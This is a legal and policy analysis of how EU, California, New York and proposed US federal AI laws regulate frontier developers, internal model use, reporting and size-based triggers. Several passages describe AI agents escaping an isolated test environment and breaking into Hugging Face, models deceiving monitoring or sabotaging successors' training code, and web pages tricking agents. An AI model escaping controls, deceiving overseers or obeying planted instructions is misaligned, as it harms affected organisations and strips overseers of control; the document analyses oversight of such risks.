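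The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request. It can also fine a provider for breaching its duties under the Act, giving incorrect or misleading information, or refusing access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so every provider with a turnover below €500 million faces the same €15 million ceiling. For a start-up with €20 million in turnover, that is three-quarters of a year's turnover, although the Commission must keep the fine proportionate.

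These powers also give the code's Model Report more force than its wording suggests. The AI Office does not approve the report before release, but if a justification in it is weak, the office can ask questions, test the model and eventually seek its withdrawal. A model could be on sale for months before the Commission acted. Signing the code does not protect a provider from such action, because the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

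The first reported use of these powers was a round of information requests that the AI Office sent in late August 2026. A request is the first step in the process and does not imply that the provider has broken the law, but an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine even if the model itself complies.

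## Models used inside the company before release or without one

A company can use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it at all. Pistillo notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025) that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Pistillo also cites a finding by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

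*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why an internal model can be more dangerous than the released version. Staff often use a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes the public version refuse harmful requests. The company may also let the model read its private code, edit experimental software, start training runs or direct other models. If a model with that access put a flaw into the code that trains its successor, the flaw could reach customers in a later product. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice it earlier, because a model with no outside users generates no complaints, press coverage or independent tests.

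A developer-level trigger seems to cover internal use easily, because a company remains a large frontier developer whether or not it releases anything. A model-level trigger could cover it too, because a model crosses the 10^25 FLOP threshold during training, wherever the company later uses it. SB 1047, for example, would have imposed duties before training began. The EU's difficulty with internal use comes from product-safety law rather than from the model-level trigger. The AI Act grew out of that law, which mostly starts to apply when a product reaches the market.

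A developer-level trigger doesn't guarantee coverage either. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to hand over code, training data and weights on request, but its ban on non-compliant deployment would cover only models that leave the developer's custody. On Kwon and Casper's reading, a company that kept its model in-house could ignore a request and face no enforcement.

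### What California and New York require

Both states define deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so internal use alone never requires a transparency report. Other American laws use the word more broadly. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that Colorado's 2024 AI Act defined "deploy" as using a high-risk system, which could include a company's use of its own system. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover internal use in separate provisions, which apply only to large frontier developers.

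The framework must explain how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. For example, a company might promise that a human will approve every change to its monitoring tools. It would then break the law if it let a model change those tools without approval, even if nobody outside the company had ever used the model.

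The framework must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper observe that whether use is extensive could depend on how long staff use the model, how much they use it, how many internal systems it connects to, or how heavily the company relies on its output. Staff might go from a few experiments with a model to using it daily without anyone making a decision that looks like a deployment.

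Kwon and Casper treat "extensive" use as the threshold for the states' internal-use duties, but the word appears only in the provision about that review. The general requirement to assess and manage internal risk has no such limit. If twenty engineers try a model for a week, the company may not have to conduct the review, but its framework must still cover the risk.

### Summaries for the state

A large frontier developer must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months by default, but both states allow another reasonable schedule. In California, the developer chooses that schedule and informs the Office of Emergency Services in writing (AGORA text). In New York, the developer must request it and the state's AI office must agree (New York State Senate text).

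In California, a company that would rather report once a year than every three months can write to the Office of Emergency Services and say that it will send its summaries each January. The law gives the office no power to refuse, though the Attorney General could argue in court that a yearly schedule is not reasonable. In New York, the company has to keep reporting quarterly unless that state's office accepts the change.

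Read literally, the provision doesn't require a company to assess anything. A company that made no assessment between January and March would have nothing to summarise in April, and neither law requires it to report that it made none.

The duty to assess comes from the framework. The company has to describe in its framework how it assesses internal risk, and it has to follow that framework. A framework that provided for no assessments would omit a required topic, but the company chooses how often and how thoroughly to assess. If it promises one assessment a year, the state may receive one summary and then none for the next nine months.

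The three-month schedule governs only when the company passes on assessments it has made. It could be argued that the legislature must have expected an assessment every quarter, since the schedule otherwise achieves little, but the wording suggests otherwise. Where the legislature wanted a regular activity, such as the yearly framework review, it required one directly.

The summaries also give the state limited information. Kwon and Casper note that companies don't have to include the underlying test data and that neither law provides an independent way to check the summaries. In their example, a company assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the model's abilities may have changed considerably, but the company may have treated each change as too small to matter.

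The two states have different rules for sharing the summaries. New York's office may pass them to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General where appropriate. California expressly permits sharing reports of critical safety incidents and reports from employees, but that permission does not cover these summaries. Its Office of Emergency Services must also limit access to them to staff with a specific need to know. California's Attorney General may therefore be less likely than New York's to see a worrying summary. Both states exempt the summaries from their public records laws.

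California relies partly on employees to fill this gap. When someone uses a large frontier developer's anonymous channel to report a concern, the company must provide monthly updates on its investigation. But these protections cover only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices the model switching off a log, but only uses it to write code, might not be covered.

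### Two readings of the AI Act

The AI Act does not say clearly whether a provider has duties for a model it uses only internally. The duties can be read as starting either when the provider places the model on the market or when training begins.

The market-placement reading has strong support in the Act's articles. Article 2 applies the Act to providers that put AI *systems* into service, but it mentions general-purpose *models* only when a provider places them on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the obligations for models apply "once" they are on the market.

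The lifecycle reading relies on Article 55, which names a model's development as a possible source of systemic risk. Under recital 114, providers should take measures along the model's entire lifecycle, and under recital 115 they should protect its cybersecurity throughout, where appropriate. Under the European Commission guidelines, that lifecycle includes training, and providers should assess risks more thoroughly before key decisions. The code of practice goes further with a measure, quoted by Pistillo, under which signatories proceed with developing, using or releasing a model only if they judge the risks acceptable.

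The best evidence for the lifecycle reading is in the articles, because a recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, and the guidelines do not bind companies. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can be before training starts. The Act must therefore apply to some models before release, at least for that purpose. Article 55's security duty would also make little sense if it began only at release, because someone could steal the weights before then.

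The lifecycle reading seems stronger for a model that the provider intends to release in the EU, though no court has settled the question. The provider also has a practical reason to follow that reading, because after the release the AI Office can ask how the provider assessed the model during development.

### Models that a company never releases

The lifecycle reading helps less when a company has no plans to release a model, because the model may never come under the Act. Pistillo separately asks whether internal use can itself count as placing a model on the market.

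The main argument that internal use can bring a model under the Act comes from another part of recital 97. If a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the Act treats the model as placed on the market. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Staff usually use a model through a coding tool or an agent, which combines the model with other software and is therefore a system. Pistillo concludes that most internal use could bring a model under the Act in this way, as do Kwon and Casper.

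Pistillo adds that excluding internal models would be odd, because the Act could then cover a company's internal use of a system built on a narrow, weak model but not its internal use of its most capable general-purpose model.

The best argument against counting internal use as market placement is also in Recital 97, which states that the obligations should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's guidelines have the same limit. Pistillo cites the guidelines as listing a model "used for internal processes" among the examples of market placement, but leaves out the condition that the processes must be essential to a product or service, or affect people's rights in the EU.

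A model used only inside the company can still count if it affects people's rights or is essential to a product or service. A model that moderates posts by European users would count because it affects their rights. A model that maintains the code of a chatbot sold in the EU is probably essential to that service. A model that only runs experiments for next year's model is a harder case, because the company could keep selling its current products without it.

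Article 2(6) adds an exception for models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo borrows two tests from EU chemicals law, the scale of the work and its purpose, to separate scientific from product-oriented research. A small model that researchers train to deceive in order to study deception would qualify as scientific, but a model that makes the company's next commercial model cheaper to train would not.

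Pistillo accepts that neither test is decisive, because particle physicists do pure science on an enormous scale and a general discovery about training methods may end up in a product. The exception is still too narrow to cover most internal use, since a company that also uses the model for commercial work fails the "sole purpose" requirement.

Where the model is used also matters. Suppose a company in San Francisco uses an unreleased model to maintain a chatbot that it sells only in the United States. If no one in the EU uses the model, there is probably no use "in the Union". If engineers in the company's Dublin office start using it too, the argument from recital 97 could apply. Pistillo notes that the meaning of "in the Union" remains unclear here, and a company could reduce its legal risk by keeping unreleased models away from staff in the EU.

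Even if the Act covers an internal model, the AI Office may learn little about it. Kwon and Casper point out that the code requires a Model Report only when a signatory places a model on the market, so for an internal model the office would mainly see the company's general framework. They give too little weight to notification, through which the Commission can learn before training starts that a model is coming and how much compute it will take (California has no equivalent). But a company that believes the Act does not cover its internal model will not notify the Commission.

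### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026, Anthropic released a model called Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of outside users but not to the general public. Even a release this limited extends a model's use beyond the company.

California would require Anthropic to publish a transparency report by the time it gave even one bank access to the model to find flaws in the bank's own software. Giving access to a safety institute that only tested the model would not require a report.

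If the model took more than 10^26 operations to train, Anthropic's framework also had to cover the company's internal use of the model, both before and after release. Anthropic would also have had to send California a summary of any assessment it made of the catastrophic risks from that use. New York's law was not yet in force.

The AI Act has no exception for small releases. Supplying a model for use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity counts as placing it on the market, even if the model is free, and the Commission's examples include access through an API. If one of the outside users was a company in Germany, Anthropic probably placed the model on the market and would have needed a Model Report under the code. If none was in the EU, the Act might apply only through Anthropic's own use of the model there.

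Anthropic published a system card, which could serve as its transparency report. Pistillo cites the card among the company documents that discuss internal deployment. Filings to the Office of Emergency Services and the AI Office are mostly confidential, and there appears to be no public record of what, if anything, Anthropic sent them about the model.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, AI agents running on the models left the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes OpenAI as saying that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that all of them refused fewer cyber requests than usual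 because of the test.

The test did not trigger a transparency report. OpenAI had not made the unreleased model available to Hugging Face in any ordinary sense, so it had not deployed the model. A law that imposes duties only at release would not have applied to that model.

SB 53's framework duty applied, assuming the models were above the compute threshold. OpenAI's framework had to cover the risk of a model circumventing oversight, and OpenAI had to follow that framework. The law does not define "internal use", so it is less clear whether a test counts. If a test is part of development instead, the framework still has to cover the test's catastrophic risks, but OpenAI might not have had to send the state a summary of its assessment of those risks.

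It is also uncertain whether the break-in was a critical safety incident. The press accounts mention no deaths or injuries and no damage near $1 billion, so the most relevant part of the definition is the one about a model that deceives its own developer. It has several elements:

- **Subverting controls.** The isolated environment was a control, and the agents got out of it.
- **Deceptive techniques against the developer.** Finding a hole in a barrier is not necessarily deceptive, although hiding the escape from OpenAI's monitoring would be.
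- **No test designed to elicit the behaviour.** OpenAI was testing cyberattack skills, not whether the agents would deceive it, so the exception for such tests probably does not apply.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** OpenAI itself later warned that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

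Deception is the weakest element. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the agents' escape, but OpenAI could have missed signs that the agents did not conceal. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, objected to the word "rogue" because OpenAI had given the models the task and the access to do it. Her objection matters less to the legal definition, which depends on the techniques a model used rather than why it used them.

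If the agents deceived nobody, OpenAI may have had no duty to report the incident to California. The definition would then not cover an agent that openly escapes its developer's controls and breaks into another company, if nobody is hurt and the damage stays below the threshold for catastrophic risk.

If the event met the definition, California's 15-day deadline would have passed by mid-August, since OpenAI publicly disclosed its role in July. There appears to be no public record of whether OpenAI filed a report. California exempts such reports from its public records law, and the office will publish only anonymous, combined information about incidents, starting with a report due on 1 January 2027. New York's 72-hour deadline had not yet taken effect.

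If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, its provider's duties covered the model's whole lifecycle, including later tests, on either reading of the Act. For the unreleased model, the result could depend on the reading. Article 2(8) would exclude the test as development activity on the market-placement reading, while on the lifecycle reading OpenAI would have had to assess and reduce the risks of a model it planned to release. But if OpenAI had built the unreleased model by further training one already on the market, the Commission's guidelines would treat the two as the same model, and the provider's duties would cover the test on either reading.

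The code's incident rules cover serious cybersecurity breaches, and Kwon and Casper read them as applying even if a model is never released. A signatory might therefore have had to report the break-in to the AI Office, even though California's definition did not cover it. No such report appears to be public, and the Commission has not said whether its August information requests were related to the incident.

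California's lawsuit over the incident relies on older laws against public nuisance and unfair competition, which don't depend on a developer-level or model-level trigger. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California also accuses OpenAI of misleading consumers and the public. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

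These older laws can apply to conduct inside a company, but their fines may be small. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the break-in one of "80 known incidents". If each incident counted as one violation, the fines would total $200,000 at the $2,500 per violation that Engadget reports. That is a fifth of the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could count the violations differently, and the changes the state wants a judge to order, including monitoring systems and secure test environments, would probably matter more than the fines.

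OpenAI has promised stronger controls on its agents and more isolated test environments, and it may have to publish and justify the resulting changes to its framework. The legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws did not think such laws would be enough. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they asked the companies to negotiate a shared, independently verified limit on the pace of development, because AI would probably advance faster than governments could act.

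### A calendar for one model

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue in 2026 plans its first frontier model, which will take 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Its engineers in California, New York and Dublin will all use the model, and the company has signed the EU code. It starts training on 1 February 2027, begins internal use on 1 June, releases the model on 1 October and releases a substantial update on 1 December. The EU column follows the lifecycle reading and treats 1 October as the date the model is placed on the market.

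| Date | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: planning | Nothing due | File a disclosure statement before training | Estimate the compute and notify the Commission within two weeks |
| 1 February: training starts | Publish and follow a framework | Publish and follow a framework | Assess risks continuously, secure the weights and put a framework in place within four weeks of notification |
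| 1 June: internal use starts | Follow the framework's rules for internal use, with a review first if the use will be extensive | Same as California | Evaluate the model at the points chosen in the framework and proceed only if the risks are acceptable |
| 1 September: three months of use | Send a summary of any internal-use risk assessment | Same as California | Continue assessing risks |
| 1 October: release | Publish a transparency report with risk summaries | Same as California | Complete the full risk assessment and give the AI Office a Model Report |
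| 1 December: substantial update | Publish a new transparency report and send the next summary | Same as California | Reassess the model and update the Model Report first, if the update materially undermines the old justification |

The January dates depend on when the company settles its plans. If it estimates the training compute on 11 January, it must notify the Commission by 25 January and have its EU framework in place four weeks later, by 22 February. The company needs its New York disclosure statement before training starts, because it becomes a large frontier developer on the first day of the run and may not develop the model in New York without the statement.

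The American framework is due that day too, although the company does not yet have a frontier model. If it spreads the training evenly over the 120 days to 1 June, it uses 2.5 × 10^24 operations a day. The total passes 10^25 on the fourth day and 10^26 on the fortieth, in mid-March. An early version that engineers tried out in February would arguably not be a frontier model, so the American rules on internal use might not apply until later, though they clearly apply by June.

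Neither state specifies when the first three-month period begins, so the September date assumes that the company counts from the start of internal use. If the company assesses the risks of internal use in May, California and New York may not receive the summary until engineers have used the model for three months. The company could tell California that it will report every six months, which would move the first summary to December.

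An incident would add more deadlines. Suppose the company discovers on 12 July that the model has deceived the company's monitoring system, in a way that meets the states' definition of an incident but poses no imminent risk of death or serious injury. The company must report it to New York by 15 July and to California by 27 July. If it is also a serious incident under the EU code, the company must send the AI Office a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

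Under the market-placement reading, the company would not have to assess risks or secure the weights under Article 55 in February or June, but it would still have to notify the Commission in January and finish the full assessment before October. The December update would not require another notification, because the Commission treats the updated version as the same model.

If the company cancels the release, it no longer has to publish the transparency reports due in October and December in either state, but the framework and summary requirements still apply. In the EU, the company's obligations depend on how the engineers in Dublin use the model. If they use it in a coding tool to maintain a chatbot that the company sells to Europeans, recital 97 suggests that the company placed the model on the market when that use began. The Model Report would then have been due on 1 June, even if the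 company never released the model.

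## Does a company's size show which developers need oversight?

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal for regular reporting is part of a wider case for developer-level triggers. Ball and Ramakrishnan made that case in July 2025, while California was still debating SB 53. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some serious risks come from a company's conduct and not from the properties of any one model.
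2. The leading companies change more slowly than their models do, so a test based on companies stays accurate for longer.
3. A high spending threshold spares small firms and lets regulators concentrate on the few companies that matter most.
4. The risks continue for as long as a company operates, so supervision should continue too.

Their sample trigger would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is only illustrative, and they would also consider a test based on compute spending alone or on several measures combined. By their count, five to ten American companies build models at the frontier.

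### Risks that come from the company

Some problems at a developer would not show up in tests of its models. For example, the developer could guard a new training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models. It could fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It could also quietly abolish an internal safeguard meant to prevent such theft and sabotage.

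Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a company has a very capable agent without secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has it. Each might look acceptable alone, but the agent could get the information from the weaker model.

These examples show that a law should regulate conduct as well as models, but a law with a model-level trigger can do both. The EU code, for example, requires a company-wide framework from any developer with at least one systemic-risk model. Ball and Ramakrishnan largely accept this, writing that a law with a model-level trigger and company-wide duties would bring many of the benefits they want and could be a sensible intermediate step. Their remaining objection is that regulators would still have to measure models.

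The first premise supports a developer-level trigger most clearly when a company has a dangerous secret but no qualifying model. Suppose a laboratory spends $2 billion a year on research and finds a way to train models with a tenth of the usual compute. If its largest model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, the laboratory is not a frontier developer under California or New York law, and neither law requires it to protect the discovery. The EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk, but the EU's security duty covers the model and its physical infrastructure, and probably not the training method. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover the laboratory.

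However, a developer-level trigger is not enough by itself. SB 53's framework duty would probably not cover the weaker model in the biology example. The July 2025 version of the bill would have handled that case better.

### How long the test stays accurate

Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators, who are mostly generalists, can follow changes in the leading companies and their budgets more easily than changes in how models work. A spending test also avoids disputes about how to count training compute.

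A new company can reach the frontier quickly, so its size may not show whether it needs oversight. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, uses the Chinese company DeepSeek to show that small organisations can develop influential and potentially risky models. It concludes that generic developer-level thresholds "seem to be generally undesirable given the current AI landscape".

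Ball and Ramakrishnan have a partial answer, because their test can stay the same when the leading companies change. A newcomer that plans to spend $1 billion this year would qualify this year. The premise therefore depends less on the same companies staying in front than on the frontier staying expensive. If $50 million became enough to train a dangerous model, a $1 billion threshold would miss a developer that spent only $50 million.

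The threshold could also become too broad. If AI budgets keep growing, companies well behind the frontier will eventually spend $1 billion a year, and legislators will have to raise the figure. That would still be easier than redefining a frontier model, because they can compare companies' budgets to find the gap between frontier developers and the rest.

### Revenue or spending?

A high threshold would spare start-ups the cost of compliance and reduce the risk that regulation entrenches the largest companies. It would also save time for the few officials who understand the technology. But a law can get these benefits without a developer-level trigger, by exempting small businesses from a model-level one or giving them lighter duties.

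Arnold and Bernardo (2025) recommend carve-outs and tiers of this kind, among other tools, in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. The Institute for Law & AI published their comments, which give their own views. They also suggest letting a company apply for an exemption if, for example, its model has fallen out of use. That would help a company that has deleted every copy of its only frontier model.

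At least for now, Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to developer-level thresholds. They argue that the special problems of foundation models come from the models themselves, not from their creators, who "vary considerably". They would use compute as a first filter and then test what the models can do.

A law that does use company size has to choose how to measure it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend matching the measure to the law's purpose, and they sort the options into four types:

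- **Developer-level**, such as the number of employees
- **Cost-level**, such as the compute or money used to train a model
- **Model-level**, such as results on tests of cyberattack skills
- **Impact-level**, such as the number of commercial users

This classification treats SB 53 as combining a cost-level threshold, 10^26 operations, with a developer-level one, $500 million in revenue. It considers revenue or head count appropriate if the purpose is to protect young companies. Senator Wiener added the revenue test to SB 53 for that reason, and revenue is a rough guide to which companies can afford to comply.

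Revenue is a much weaker guide to danger. Bommasani and colleagues warn that conventional measures of business size can miss important AI developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, for example, may be small by head count. The same measures can bring in huge companies from other industries that are only exploring AI. California's compute requirement helps exclude those companies, but the law can still miss a laboratory that spends heavily while earning little revenue.

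AI spending is better on both counts because it measures the activity that creates the risk. The California report criticizes customary business measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, so its criticism applies much less to Ball and Ramakrishnan's test than to revenue. A laboratory that achieved a great deal with little money would still fall outside the test, as DeepSeek's example suggests.

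Spending is harder to measure than revenue. Auditors routinely check a company's revenue, but they may have no reason to separate its AI research spending from its other spending. Suppose a company pays $1.5 billion for chips and uses them 60% for research and 40% to serve customers. Its research spending could be $1.5 billion, or $900 million if only the research share counts, or $180 million a year if its accounts also spread the cost over five years. Only the first figure is above $1 billion, and the sample wording does not specify which to use.

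Spending and revenue triggers also give different results for an ageing company. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on research in 2027, then cuts the budget to $200 million a year while millions of people keep using its model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover it in 2027 and 2028 but not in 2029. California's would cover it as long as its revenue in the preceding year stayed above $500 million. Revenue is the better measure when an old model is still widely used, though spending works better for a new laboratory that has no product.

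Outsiders would struggle to check either figure for a private company. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York to warn that when companies alone decide whether a rule applies to them, many may conclude that it does not.

### Splitting a company to stay below the line

Suppose a company splits a $1.8 billion research budget equally among three subsidiaries, and each spends its $600 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording does not add up the spending of related companies, so on its face none of the three would qualify.

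They expect courts to see through such schemes, because other areas of law already have ways of doing so:

- **Veil piercing.** A court can make a company's owners answer for its obligations if they have abused its separate legal identity.
- **Substantive consolidation.** A bankruptcy court can pool the assets and debts of related companies.
- **The integrated enterprise test.** Labour law can treat nominally separate companies as one employer, depending on how far they share ownership, management, operations and control of labour relations.
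- **Common control tests.** Banking law sets out when one company controls another, for instance by holding 25% of a class of its voting shares.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think these techniques would work especially well in AI, because so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier that a sham reorganisation would stand out.

That may be true, but most of these doctrines work case by case and after the fact. A regulator could spend years in court before the company had to publish anything. It is simpler to write a law that counts affiliates' revenue whether or not anyone acted in bad faith, as California and New York did.

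The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, also counts affiliates. It defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition excludes a parent that owns a laboratory directly, with no company in between. That is probably a drafting mistake, since the California definition covers both direct and indirect control, and a court might overlook the mistake. But a company hoping to stay in a lower tier could still argue for the literal reading.

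Adding up affiliates' spending does not help when neither company controls the other. Two independent laboratories could each spend $700 million on a model they train together, and neither would reach $1 billion. New York's phrase about persons "acting in concert" might allow their spending to be counted together. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention the same idea in their conclusion, but not in their sample wording.

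A model-level trigger avoids this problem because training the joint model takes the same amount of compute whoever pays for it. Arnold and Bernardo consider training compute hard to circumvent for similar reasons, though they admit that distilled and derivative models are an obstacle, as the gap in the EU's one-third rule shows.

### Dangerous models from small companies

In finding (n) of SB 53, the California legislature acknowledged the main weakness of a size test, which is that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. It added that further legislation may then be necessary. The legislature was therefore assuming only that the largest companies would be the main source of danger for a while.

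Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law covering only the biggest spenders might not be adequate if many companies could build a model that helps people make biological weapons. They argue that such a law would still be necessary, because the most advanced models would have risks of their own, such as sophisticated deception during training, and society would need to learn about those risks first from the companies at the frontier.

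That is a good argument for a developer-level trigger, but it does not show that such a trigger is enough on its own. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no "very good answer" for anything behind the frontier. If only a few companies were involved, a second law could cover them with a lower threshold. If there were many, governments might restrict who can possess or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They most firmly support investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly with the help of frontier models.

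The EU can address this problem more directly because the Commission can designate a small company's model as posing systemic risk. Every size test described here could miss the outside company's student model in the earlier distillation example, but the Commission could still designate it. However, the Commission would first have to notice the model, and a company with few employees and no systemic-risk duties is easy to overlook.

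A law could instead start to apply when tests show that a model is dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give companies a reason not to test, since finding a dangerous ability would bring new duties. A size threshold avoids this problem because a company's budget doesn't depend on what its tests find. This is one of the best arguments for a size threshold, especially while governments depend on developers for most of what they know about new models.

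### What banks and AI developers have in common

The fourth premise draws on financial regulation, where many rules depend on an institution's size. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of American banks with at least $250 billion in assets, which the Federal Reserve scrutinizes more closely.

Financial rules can be activity-based or entity-based. An activity-based rule applies to anyone who does a particular thing. It might require every lender to state the interest rate on a loan. An entity-based rule applies to an institution as a whole. It might require a bank to be able to absorb a certain amount of losses.

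Banks need entity-based rules because activities that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Suppose a bank has made $100 billion in long-term loans, using $92 billion from depositors and $8 billion from its owners. If loans worth $3 billion go bad, the owners bear the loss. If $10 billion goes bad, the bank can no longer repay all its depositors, and those who suspect this will rush to withdraw their money. Inspecting loans and deposit accounts one at a time would not reveal this risk.

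Ball and Ramakrishnan see AI companies as similar to banks. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its internal processes can quickly make a safe product dangerous. An AI company also runs its models every day, while attackers look for ways around the safeguards. Web pages can contain hidden instructions that trick an agent into revealing a user's data. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses depend on the same system, one failure could disrupt many parts of the economy even if the model has no unusual ability to cause harm.

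They contrast this with medicines, where the law starts from the individual product. Once a company ships a drug, events inside the company can usually do little to make that drug more dangerous. But the contrast does not show that a product-level trigger is unsuitable for continuing risks. American regulators collect reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale, just as the EU code requires monitoring after a model's release.

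The comparison with banks is weaker in another respect, because a bank's size is part of the danger. The failure of a bank with $1 trillion in assets would hurt far more people than the failure of one with $100 million. An AI company's size is only a clue to what its models can do. If a company with thirty employees and a company with thirty thousand published the weights of the same model, the danger from misuse would be much the same.

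Size also matters less in banking, where regulators supervise small banks too and the $250 billion threshold only adds scrutiny. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger would leave a company below its threshold with no duties under the law. California's two tiers are closer to the banking model, although the lower tier involves much less oversight than a small bank receives.

Regulators can also measure a bank's assets, debts and losses in dollars, but they have no common unit for the risk that a model will deceive its developer. A bank can stop making new loans, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot control what others do with them, so supervising the developer more closely would not help with those copies.

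The example of finance therefore best supports a size test where the danger comes from scale or from how a company's activities fit together. The support is weaker where a single model is dangerous whoever owns it. An activity-based rule suits that case better, and a compute threshold works much like one, since it applies to anyone who trains a large enough model. Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz call the two approaches "complementary" in the title of their article on finance, which Ball and Ramakrishnan cite.

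A developer-level trigger does not create bank-style supervision. California and New York have no inspectors who work with a company year after year. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a standing federal team to examine each developer's safety practices, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Other officials would test the developers' models. ARI recommends doing both because tests can show that a model has crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, while inspections can show that the company never ran the tests.

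### The federal proposals of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. Its trigger closely resembled California's. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), its main duties would have applied to companies that had trained the most powerful models and had more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies the draft would have covered.

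Seven weeks later, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which contains a new version of the safety rules. It keeps the compute threshold but adds AI spending to the test and lowers the revenue requirement. It also has three tiers, and each tier includes all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
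| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A published framework, a yearly audit, registration and reports on risks, including from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent organisation |

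Spending will usually determine whether a company falls in the large tier, since revenue of $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of California's threshold. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the upper tiers as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures", but does not explain the change from the June draft. One likely advantage is that the new test would cover a company that spends heavily on AI long before its sales reach $500 million.

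The bill also addresses some accounting problems in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample. Under the House text, spending counts when a company pays or owes the money, even if its accounts spread the cost over several years. The 36-month period also keeps companies in the upper tiers for longer. The developer that spent $2 billion in 2027 and $200 million a year afterwards would stay in the large tier until late 2030, if its 2027 spending was even across the year and its revenue stayed high enough. Under the bill, each company's status is checked on the first day of every month, and a new large developer has at least 90 days to publish its framework, while California allows no grace period.

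The sponsors give two main reasons for the bill's design. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* quotes Rep. Obernolte as saying the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". His office adds that a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The bill would bar states from imposing their own new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and the summary from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets.

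The bill would assign developers to tiers by compute, revenue and spending, and a company would not move up a tier because its model turned out to be unusually dangerous. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that obligations would depend on what a system can do, but the bill's text does not support that description. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders suspending work on a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the size of its developer, and this power is the closest the bill comes to a capability test.

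ARI's blueprint has a single tier, which would cover any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. ARI wants to limit the rules to a "handful of well-resourced frontier developers" because it thinks the most serious risks are concentrated there. It also wants the regulator to replace the compute threshold with a definition based on capabilities once a workable one exists.

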